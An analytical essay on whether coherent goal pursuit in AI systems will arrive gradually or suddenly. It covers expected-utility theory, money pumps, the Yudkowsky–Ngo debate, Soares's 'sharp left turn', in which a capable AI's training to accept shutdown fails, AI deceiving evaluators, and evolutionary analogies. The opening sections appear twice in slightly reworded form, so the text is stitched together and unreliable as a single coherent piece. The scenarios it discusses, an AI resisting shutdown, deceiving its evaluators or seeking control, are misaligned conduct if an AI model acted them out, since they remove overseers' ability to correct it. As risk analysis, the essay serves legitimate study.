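# Whether coherent goal pursuit in AI systems will emerge gradually or abruptly

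## What coherence means and what would count as a sudden arrival

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether AI systems will come to pursue goals coherently, and whether that will happen gradually or abruptly. In the broadest sense, a system is coherent to the degree that its choices fit one consistent set of goals and beliefs. The question is part of a larger concern about misalignment risk, the possibility that a very capable system might competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that this scenario requires both a wrong goal and a system that keeps optimizing for it over a long time.

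If dangerous goal pursuit develops gradually, weak systems will show clumsy early forms of it, and researchers can study these, test remedies and learn which ones fail. If it emerges abruptly, the first system to show it may already be strong enough to resist correction, and years of research on earlier systems may not apply to it.

### Expected utility and the money pump

Much of the argument starts from ideal-agent theory, a body of results about agents that choose without error. The theory describes such an agent with two sets of numbers: a utility u(o) for each possible outcome o, which measures how much the agent values it, and a probability p(o) that the outcome follows from a given action. The expected utility of the action is the sum of the products:

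EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In it, an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and toss a coin, giving it one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The offer is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple is worth, so the agent should accept. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every utility would leave every choice the same.

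The usual argument for choosing this way is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A, and the agent pays. The trader offers B for C, and the agent pays again. Then the trader offers A for B, and the agent pays a third time. The agent now has A again, is 3 units poorer, and will accept the same trades again. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

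The philosopher Johan Gustafsson says in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that to show rationality requires something, one must show that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for a thing it could have kept for free, while knowing the whole series of offers in advance. The three swaps above don't meet this standard, but he builds more elaborate versions that are meant to. He defends three axioms this way. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. For a fourth axiom, continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Together, the four axioms entail expected utility theory, at least for gambles with finitely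 many outcomes.

Yudkowsky concludes only that if people cannot catch a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence going round in circles, it should by default look to them, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximizer. This is a claim about outward behaviour, so the machine need not contain a table of utilities. It also doesn't settle what the machine would value, since any consistent ordering of A, B and C would stop the losses. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

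A consistent agent is not necessarily dangerous. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) grants that a true maximizer would be dangerous under many utility functions, because it would have a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the outcome, which could be nearly everything. This explains the interest in what can be called coherent optimization, the reliable steering of the world towards outcomes that rank high on one consistent ordering. But exact maximization is computationally infeasible, so every real system falls short of it to some degree. Grace describes a scale that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She also doubts that a single scale is enough, because a tendency to become more consistent may be quite different from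 already being consistent.

### Four properties under one name

People in this debate use "coherence" for at least four properties, and a system can have one without another.

Preference coherence is consistency among a system's stated or revealed choices, and it is the property that a money pump tests. A restaurant guide that scores every restaurant out of ten has perfect preference coherence, because comparisons based on numerical scores can't form a cycle, but the guide does nothing to get anyone a table.

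Error consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at one task fail in the same way. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has complete error consistency, even though it has no goal. Hägele and colleagues measure the reverse, error-incoherence, which is the share of a system's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a constant bias. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample. Such a measure describes how a system fails but not how often. An archer whose misses go in random directions has low error consistency, even if she hits the target 99 times in 100.

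Persistence means keeping to one aim through a long task despite obstacles. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes this property in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), where a system "keeps reorienting towards some target" whatever gets in its way. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which leaves aside what happens inside the machine. Developers of tests for AI agents also often mean persistence when they write about coherence. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine, where it has to order stock, track inventory and set prices. Each job is simple, but performance often deteriorates over long runs.

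A later and larger test had similar results. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had each of five agents run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four of the five did worse than a rule-based program for inventory control. The program applies the same rules on day 180 as on day 1, so it never drifts from its goal or pursues another. Earnings are an imprecise measure of persistence, since an agent can stick to its aim and still set bad prices. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tries to isolate persistence with small purpose-built tests that treat it, dexterity and adaptability as separate ingredients of success at long tasks.

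Cross-situational goals are aims that a system carries from one context to another, whatever anyone asked it to do. A system can be persistent without having such goals. A chess program ranks positions consistently and keeps playing to win however its opponent replies, but, as a commenter on Soares's essay observed, it does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over or just refuse to move its pieces. Similarly, an AI assistant asked to book a journey may keep trying despite a sold-out train and a broken website, then help the next customer cancel the same trip just as persistently. Another commenter described this as the difference between being able to pursue goals and having a goal.

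Most present systems seem to resemble that assistant. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as mostly reactive, answering prompts without stable goals that last across interactions. Even within a single task, their goals can be easy to disrupt. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), the researchers gave capable models a record of a weaker agent that had drifted from its assigned goal. The models often drifted too instead of returning to the goal, although how often this happened depended heavily on the environment.

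*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports an internal representation of the sub-goal that a model is about to carry out. The representation is abstract enough to trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, and a lightweight probe can translate it into plain English. It counts as a goal in a thin sense, but the model moves on to the next sub-goal once this one is complete, which is far from having an aim that persists when the user changes.

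Cross-situational goals are also the hardest of the four to observe. Researchers can count preference cycles and time how long an agent stays on task, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds no established method for reliably attributing goals to an agent. Its case study had to combine behaviour with probes of internal representations to characterise one agent navigating a two-dimensional grid. A goal that had grown undetected for years would therefore seem to arrive suddenly once someone built a better test.

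### Gradual or abrupt, measured against what

How fast a property changes depends on whether it is plotted against training steps within a single run, model size, successive generations of models, or calendar time. The same growth can look sudden on one of these scales and gradual on another.

Suppose the share of week-long jobs a system can finish rises by 10 percentage points each time model size doubles. Measured against model size, this growth is steady. If a company releases a model that finishes 20% of such jobs, and its next model is 16 times as large, the new model will have gone through four doublings and will finish 60%. Customers would see the product change suddenly from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

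A model might also acquire most of its persistence in the last hundredth of a three-month training run, which is less than a day. If each generation does this but ends up only slightly more persistent than the one before, persistence rises suddenly within each run but gradually across generations.

Calendar time probably matters most for safety research, because experiments take months however smoothly coherence increases. Model generations matter too, because each one gives researchers a new system to experiment on. Training steps matter because developers can save copies of a model partway through training. If someone tests them, these copies could provide the intermediate systems that a big jump in size skips.

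The choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of axis. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a simple program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Prediction error fell along a smooth power law as the networks grew. But when the networks ran on their own predictions, the constant part of their error shrank much faster with size than the random part, so the larger networks had less error consistency. In Qwen3, a family of language models tested at up to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on general-knowledge questions improved steadily with size. Error consistency rose on the easy questions but stayed level or fell on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest is noisy. These models are small by current standards, and I would not rely on the exact slopes. It is safer to infer that error consistency can rise or fall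 while capability improves smoothly.

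## What coherence means and what would count as a sudden arrival

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether AI systems will come to pursue goals coherently, and whether that will happen gradually or abruptly. In the broadest sense, a system is coherent to the degree that its choices fit one consistent set of goals and beliefs. The question is part of a larger concern about misalignment risk, the possibility that a very capable system could competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scenario requires both a wrong goal and a system that keeps optimizing for it over a long time.

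If dangerous goal pursuit develops gradually, weak systems will show clumsy early forms of it, which researchers can study to learn which remedies fail. If it appears suddenly, the first system to show it may already be strong enough to resist correction, and years of research on earlier systems may not apply because those systems were too different.

### Expected utility and the money pump

Much of the argument starts from ideal-agent theory, a body of results about agents that choose without error. The theory describes such an agent with two sets of numbers: a utility u(o) for each possible outcome o, which measures how much the agent values it, and a probability p(o) that the outcome follows from a given action. The expected utility of the action is the sum of the products:

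EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to swap the agent's apple for a coin toss that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The offer is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so the agent should accept. The units are arbitrary, because doubling every utility would leave every choice the same.

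The usual argument that an agent should choose like this is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has A again, is 3 units poorer, and will accept the same trades again. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

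The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a high standard for arguments of this type in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He holds that to show that rationality requires something, one must show that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for a thing it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole series of offers in advance. The three swaps above don't meet this standard as they stand, and he builds more elaborate versions that are meant to. He defends three axioms this way. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence means that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which one the agent prefers. For a fourth axiom, continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Together, the four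 axioms entail expected utility theory, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that if people cannot find circular preferences in a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence, then by default it should look to them, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximizer. This is a fairly modest claim about outward behaviour, so the machine need not contain a table of utilities. The claim also leaves open what the machine would value, since any consistent ordering of A, B and C would stop the losses. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that money pumps rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

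Consistency alone does not show that an agent is dangerous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) grants that true maximizers would be dangerous, because under many utility functions they have a reason to control anything that gives them leverage over the outcome, which could be nearly everything. This is why there is interest in coherent optimization, the reliable steering of the world towards outcomes that rank high on one consistent ordering. But exact maximization is computationally out of reach, so every real system falls short of it. Grace describes a scale with a thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also works the windows further along, and much further along a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. She also doubts that a single scale is enough, because a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may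 be quite different from how consistent it already is.

### Four properties under one name

Her doubt applies to the word "coherence" itself. People in this debate use it for at least four properties, and a system can have one without having another.

Preference coherence is consistency among a system's stated or revealed choices, and a money pump tests for it. A restaurant guide that scores every restaurant out of ten has perfect preference coherence, because comparisons based on numerical scores can't form a cycle, but the guide doesn't act to achieve anything, such as booking a table.

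Error consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at one task fail in the same way. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has complete error consistency, even though it has no goal. Hägele and colleagues measure the reverse, error-incoherence, which is the share of a system's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a constant bias. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, a question about disconnection, it responded differently in nearly every sample. The measure describes how a system fails but not how often. An archer who hits the target 99 times in 100 and misses in a random direction on the last shot has low error consistency but is still dangerous to anyone standing in front of the target.

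Persistence means keeping to one aim through a long task despite obstacles. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes persistence in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), where a system "keeps reorienting towards some target" whatever gets in its way. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which leaves aside what happens inside the machine. Developers of tests for AI agents also often mean persistence when they write about coherence. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine, where it must order stock, track inventory and set prices. Each job is very simple, but performance often deteriorates over long runs.

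A later and larger test gave similar results. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had each of five agents run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four of the five did worse than a rule-based program for inventory control. The program never drifts from its task, because it follows the same rules on day 180 as on day 1, yet it has no aims outside the vending business. Earnings are an imprecise measure of persistence, since an agent can stick to its aim and still set bad prices. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tries to isolate persistence with small purpose-built tests that treat it, dexterity and adaptability as separate ingredients of success at long tasks.

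Cross-situational goals are aims that a system carries from one context to another, whatever anyone asked it to do. A system can be persistent without having such goals. A chess program ranks positions consistently and keeps trying to win however its opponent replies. But, as a commenter on Soares's essay observed, the program does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over or refuse to move its pieces. Similarly, an AI assistant asked to book a journey may keep trying despite a sold-out train and a broken website, then work just as persistently to cancel the same trip for the next customer. Another commenter described this as the difference between being able to pursue goals and having a goal.

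Most present systems seem to resemble that assistant. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as mostly reactive, answering prompts without goals that stay stable across interactions. Even within a single task, models can easily lose sight of their goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that models given a record of a weaker agent drifting from its assigned goal often drifted too and failed to correct course, although the effect depended heavily on the environment.

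*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that models have an internal code for the sub-goal they are about to carry out. The code is abstract enough to trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, and a light probe can translate it into plain English. The sub-goal counts as a goal in a thin sense, but the model moves on to the next one once it is complete, which is far from having an aim that persists from one user to the next.

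Cross-situational goals are also the hardest of the four to observe. Researchers can count preference cycles and time how long an agent stays on task, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to an agent. Its case study used both behavioural tests and probes of internal representations to characterise one agent navigating a two-dimensional grid. This makes a sudden arrival harder to identify, because a goal that grew undetected for years would seem to appear once someone built a better test.

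### Gradual or abrupt, measured against what

How sudden a change looks depends on whether it is measured against training steps within a single run, model size, successive generations of models, or calendar time. The same growth can look gradual on one of these scales and abrupt on another.

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of week-long jobs a system can finish rises by 10 percentage points each time model size doubles, so performance improves smoothly with size. If a company releases a model that finishes 20% of these jobs, and its next model is 16 times as large, that is four doublings, and the new model finishes 60%. Customers see a sudden change from a product that fails at most of these jobs to one that finishes most of them.

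Coherence can also emerge abruptly during training but increase gradually across generations of models. Each generation might acquire most of its persistence in the last hundredth of a three-month training run, which is less than a day, yet end up only slightly more persistent than the generation before.

For safety research, calendar time probably matters most, because experiments take months however smooth the curve is. Model generations also matter, because each one gives researchers a new system to experiment on. Training steps matter because developers can save copies of a model during a run and, if someone tests them, those copies could supply the intermediate systems that a big jump in size skips.

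The choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of axis. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Prediction error fell smoothly with network size, following a power law. But when the networks ran on their own predictions, the constant part of their error shrank with size much faster than the random part, so larger networks had less error consistency. The researchers also tested Qwen3 language models of up to 32 billion parameters, whose performance on general-knowledge questions improved steadily with size. Error consistency rose on the easy questions but stayed level or fell on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest is noisy. These models are small by current standards, and the exact slopes may not carry over to larger ones. Still, error consistency can evidently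 rise or fall while capability improves smoothly.

### Three forecasts and Soares's crux

With four properties and four axes, the sentence "AI will become coherent suddenly" has sixteen possible readings. The one most relevant to risk is roughly that coherent optimization toward cross-situational goals goes from barely present to strong in less time than researchers need to learn from the systems in between.

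There are three competing forecasts. The first is that coherent optimization will emerge suddenly, because the structure behind it is simple and will generalize very widely and fast once a system learns it during training. The second is that systems will pick up the ingredients gradually, with a lot of messy, useful progress before anything dangerous. The third is that greater capability will not bring coherent optimization, and that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

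In 2021, while moderating a long written exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Soares gave the best-known statement of what divides the first two camps. Ngo leaned towards the gradual view and Yudkowsky held the sudden one. Soares suggested that a key crux was whether to expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition", which people could study and learn to align, so that they could readily align the scary kind when it came. He also phrased the crux as whether cognition that is not yet scary could be powerful enough to end the period of acute risk by itself. If it could, people would not need to build the dangerous kind to be safe from it.

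Soares did not define "scary", and coherent optimization is a reasonable reading of it. His formulation also requires more than slow growth. The regime has to be long, people have to use it for study, and what they learn has to apply to later systems. Gradual growth ensures only that the regime is long. For example, persistence could grow visibly for ten years while cross-situational goals appeared only in the last few months. There would then have been a longish regime, but people would have learned mostly about persistence from it.

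## The case that coherent agency arrives suddenly

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo spent two long sessions arguing about whether an AI could become brilliant at science without also becoming good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky gave his reasons there for expecting little pre-scary cognition. He later asked readers not to attribute a "main idea" to him, because what he argues depends on what the other person finds hard to believe. The transcript consists of his replies to one sceptic, and he left some of the steps between those replies unstated.

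### Deep patterns and red cars

Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are much less agentic, meaning roughly that they would lack large aims and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, since it could handle a range of reasoning tasks without pursuing much of anything.

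Yudkowsky replied that difficult problems share a structure, in that solving them means searching through possible actions for one whose results in a complicated world score well by some measure. He calls this consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their predicted effects, not the ethical doctrine. A mathematician does it when she looks for smaller theorems that lead to the one she wants. A scientist does more of it, because designing an experiment means finding a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true.

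A hard problem contains many subproblems, and Yudkowsky expects a system in training to find a set of patterns that fit together and work on all of them before it learns a separate trick for each. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps that reduce its errors. If one pattern helps with every task, training on each task moves the network towards it. A pattern that general will also work on problems that weren't in the training.

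Yudkowsky's example is a system trained to drive red cars. Its developers could also train it to refuse to drive blue ones, but an excellent driver of red cars would probably still be able to drive blue ones, because the driving is the same. The red car stands for something people want, such as a design for microscopic machines, and the blue car stands for outwitting the people in charge. Yudkowsky claimed that the first good driver gradient descent finds will probably be able to drive both, not that a red-only driver is impossible.

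Ngo tried to separate the two by imagining a planner that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but argued that if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical, the same planner would produce plans that work in the real world. He thought the danger came from a search strong enough to find effective plans, whatever goals the system has, if any.

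Yudkowsky's reason for expecting coherent agency to arrive suddenly is clearest in a later discussion with Ngo about what it takes to do science. He described scientific work as many shallow and medium steps with an occasional very deep one, which don't add up to science until all the pieces are there. On this view, a system could acquire most of the pieces with little gain in ability, then suddenly become much more capable once it acquired the last one.

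The weak point of this argument is the premise that the same patterns underlie science and taking over the world. Ngo was asking whether mathematics and seizing power are as alike as red and blue cars, which differ only in their paint. When he asked what the two have in common, Yudkowsky said that he had never had much luck explaining it to anyone, and that people might need homework exercises he hadn't yet worked out. Ngo also noted that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together, which is the opposite of the bias Yudkowsky was warning him about. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

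Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a testable disagreement over persistence. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reasons powerfully for that long, but after a week or a month it forgets what it is doing because nobody trained it to remember. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, trained on passages of about 380 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and then coped with about 4,000. He said a hundredfold increase wouldn't have surprised him either, while Ngo said it would have surprised him a little. They were closer on persistence than on power-seeking, and even a hundredfold increase would take an agent trained on day-long experiments only a little past three months.

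### Yudkowsky's 2021 forecasts and their record

In those sessions Yudkowsky made several claims about where AI was heading, and five years of progress now bear on them.

He described GPT-3 as a mass of memorized shallow patterns. He and Ngo agreed on a test, which was to give a system a problem slightly outside its training data and watch it fail. He began to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but took it back because Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two abilities were closely related. He also conceded that GPT-3 was real evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

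Yudkowsky made a more specific forecast in the later session. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write reasonable science papers that were actually correct. For GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training, his answer was still largely no. He said he couldn't absolutely rule out that someone would manage it within five years by some use of shallow methods, but he would be surprised.

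Those five years are now nearly over. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, though it seems at first to count against him. He told Ngo that a shallow mind might prove a famous conjecture through breadth of memory and depth of search, and both men expected AI to master mathematics before science.

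AI agents have done less well on work without a proof checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit the order of events Yudkowsky expected.

His distinction fits almost any outcome. If a model does something impressive, either the task needed less depth than people thought or the model has acquired some depth. He partly recognized this problem, and compared it to the old complaint that whatever a computer can do stops counting as AI. Calling GPT-3 shallow is a reasonable description of that model, but it doesn't help much in predicting its successors without a way to measure depth independently of the result.

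Yudkowsky usually treats the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny, because all humans have much the same brain, but he told Ngo that in this case it might make a structural difference. He thought a system at the village idiot level that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about a system at Einstein's level. He later raised his estimate of the gap a little, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating play. He still thought it would be odd to have a long period in which AIs talked like people and were ambitious enough to run their own companies but weren't much good at science.

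Chatbots that talk like people have been around for years, which counts somewhat against him. But most of the agents in *AutoVend* did worse than a simple program at running vending machines, so the condition about running companies isn't met. The larger problem is that current models don't fit on the ladder from the idiot to Einstein. Some write research mathematics and others can't keep a vending business in order, and neither kind belongs at any point between the two. If that unevenness lasts, it may be impossible to measure how long the climb from idiot to Einstein takes.

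Only the third claim includes a number. Yudkowsky said that he mostly expected less than five years between AI at a strange, roughly human level and AI that would destroy the world if someone gave it enough computing power. He was less sure of this than of other things he said. The five years begin when AI reaches that roughly human level, not in 2021, but he didn't say what would count as reaching it. If GPT-4 reached it in March 2023, the five years end in March 2028, but they haven't begun if present systems are still too uneven to count as roughly human.

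Finally, he suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for using GPT-3's method with a bigger network, would not by itself reach a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI began releasing a model named GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it can't show whether he was right, because developers have stopped relying on layers alone. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, writes that systems such as OpenAI's o1 probably also learned by trial and error on problems with known answers. He adds that recent models have improved through new training data and new ways of training and running them, as well as more layers.

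Yudkowsky expected dangerous AI to have a feature that GPT-3 lacked, the ability to search further ahead when given more computing power. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has this ability. Models such as o1 can also use more computing power, by working on a problem for longer before answering, so he was right about the missing feature. However, a commenter on Byrnes's essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that steady gains from this kind of thinking require exponentially more computing. The gains were also uneven. Byrnes had heard that the new training helped with science and mathematics problems but made the models slightly worse at poetry.

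Yudkowsky was right that developers would add something to plain scaling, but less accurate about what they would add. He suspected that systems unlike GPT would end the world before GPT's descendants came near superintelligence. So far, the most capable systems have been GPT's descendants with additions.

### The sharp left turn

Soares gave the sudden view its best-known name, the "sharp left turn", in 2022. He expects some team to build an AI that works well far outside its training, mastering fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. It wouldn't need training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. At the same moment, its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers intended, would prove shallow and fail.

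To explain why the two diverge, he starts with the image of a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about dividing up apples. When a system gets such a lesson wrong, its predictions or plans fail and training corrects it, so systems that start in different places end up with similar skills.

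The well doesn't determine what the system uses its skills for. The same arithmetic, for example, can balance a charity's accounts or a smuggler's. A system with the wrong goal can also pass every test its makers set if behaving correctly in the tests serves that goal, and training then has nothing to correct. Soares says no well of similar strength pulls goals towards the ones people prefer.

He also argues that the slide will damage the alignment that training had achieved. In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its AIs in games to follow plain-English objectives, to let certain characters remove them from play and to leave the Minecraft landscape alone. The company teaches them to answer moral questions well too, and concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the turn. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because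 accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that keeps running can do more for nearly any goal than one that doesn't.

Speed matters less in this argument than the name suggests. Soares says he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. Humans can't do that, yet they became far more capable than other animals.

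A reviewer of the essay *Sharp Left Turn* complains that people keep missing the mechanism and tries to spell it out. A network in training starts as a fuzzy collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. Training strengthens the parts that are better at achieving things, because they contribute more to performance, and the whole network comes to resemble them. This can happen gradually or in a single switch, like the jumps that researchers have seen when a small network stops memorizing answers and finds the general rule. Either way, training favours a more coherent agent because it performs better, and nothing requires that agent to keep the goals that the fuzzy collection had been serving. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well, but the explanation is useful because it implies that a slow change would be just as bad for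 alignment as a sudden one, although people would have longer to notice it.

Others think the free parameter is easier to set than Soares allows. As Byrnes summarizes them, Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue that people can have preferences about things they have no idea how to do. For example, Byrnes is firmly against making a super-plague, though he doesn't know how to make one. If training can give an AI such preferences, they could guide it even in actions well beyond its abilities at the time, and alignment would generalize further than capability. Byrnes replies that this depends on how firmly the AI holds the preferences and whether they would survive a long series of new ideas and options that its training never covered.

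Soares's argument is also hard to test. He wrote that GPT's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence, and that systems will keep improving on measures of alignment before the left turn without this meaning much. He accepted that sceptics would therefore probably stay sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might systems passing certain capability thresholds without a left turn. But he couldn't say what the thresholds were, only that he hoped to recognise them. Systems have passed many capability thresholds since 2022, but without a list drawn up in advance, we can't tell whether this counts against his theory.

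### MIRI's statement of 2025

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates the case for readers with no background in the subject. It keeps the claim that AI will spend little time at human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught program, went from no knowledge of the game to playing far better than any human in three days. Roughly the same history had led Yudkowsky to widen his gap in 2021. However, the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and few jobs are like that.

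The statement describes goal pursuit as emerging more gradually than the 2021 transcripts do. MIRI holds that solving long problems is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, and so expects systems to look more goal-oriented as they get better at long tasks. It mentions that o1 plans more and acts more tenaciously than earlier language models, which is an increase in persistence from one generation to the next. MIRI also advises people to stop thinking of AI as "human-level" and to expect weak systems to mix superhuman and subhuman skills. This view fits the record better than the ladder from idiot to Einstein did.

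The point at which experience stops helping is still abrupt. MIRI says that many alignment problems don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the first critical attempt. But it also says that the first AIs to cross risky thresholds, such as plotting to deceive their evaluators, are bad at it, and that observers take false comfort from this. Researchers can study these clumsy attempts as an early form of the problem. MIRI objects to how people react to such warnings, which is hard to do without granting that some warnings come.

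### What human evolution can show

Most versions of the sudden case rely on human evolution, the only observed example of general intelligence developing. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do this on the savannah. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start to pursue it, and they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. Meanwhile, as Soares points out, they built machines that could fly faster and higher than any other species and carry more weight.

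Yudkowsky thinks narrow selection pressure can produce general ability, and he uses the leap in human intelligence as an example. In his account, selection rewarded chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. Outwitting rivals required modelling other minds, and a brain that can do that can also model itself, which helped its intelligence to generalize. The savannah and the selection pressure stayed the same throughout, but humans eventually became able to build nuclear power plants.

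Pope objected in 2023 that the sharpness came from a peculiarity of evolution. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, it takes about 1.2 billion small learning steps. In most species, death wipes out all of them, and only a slight change in the genes carries over. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned. If even one part in 10,000 gets through, each generation passes on more than 100,000 steps' worth of learning, compared with the single step that evolution takes. In Pope's account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the leap came when culture began to preserve some of what they learned.

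AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into one large training run, and don't discard a billion steps of learning for each one they keep. So there is no comparable reserve that some final ingredient could release. Pope thinks AI could still take off quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems coming to do most AI research. But he expects those processes to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and to leave room for experiments along the way.

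Ngo had raised the point about culture in 2021. Yudkowsky answered that AI will have its own sources of abrupt change, since people can run more AI but can't enlarge a human brain or link several together. He added that complicated histories usually contain thresholds as well as smooth trends, so the history of AI probably will too. Ngo replied that humans will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do, which smooths out the thresholds. He said our own rise would have been more gradual if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from. Ngo's argument seems stronger, at least while people remain involved. Even if there are some thresholds, that doesn't tell us where they lie or how large they are.

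Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism but still expects a left turn. He thinks the better comparison treats the genome as the training code and a human lifetime as the training run. He replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs human brains and drives 100,000 years ago so that people will spread their genes. She tests them in the Africa of the time, finds that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Arguably she should still be pleased, since people have children and haven't died out, but she is certainly surprised. Without anyone improving their brains, people had changed their circumstances beyond what her tests covered.

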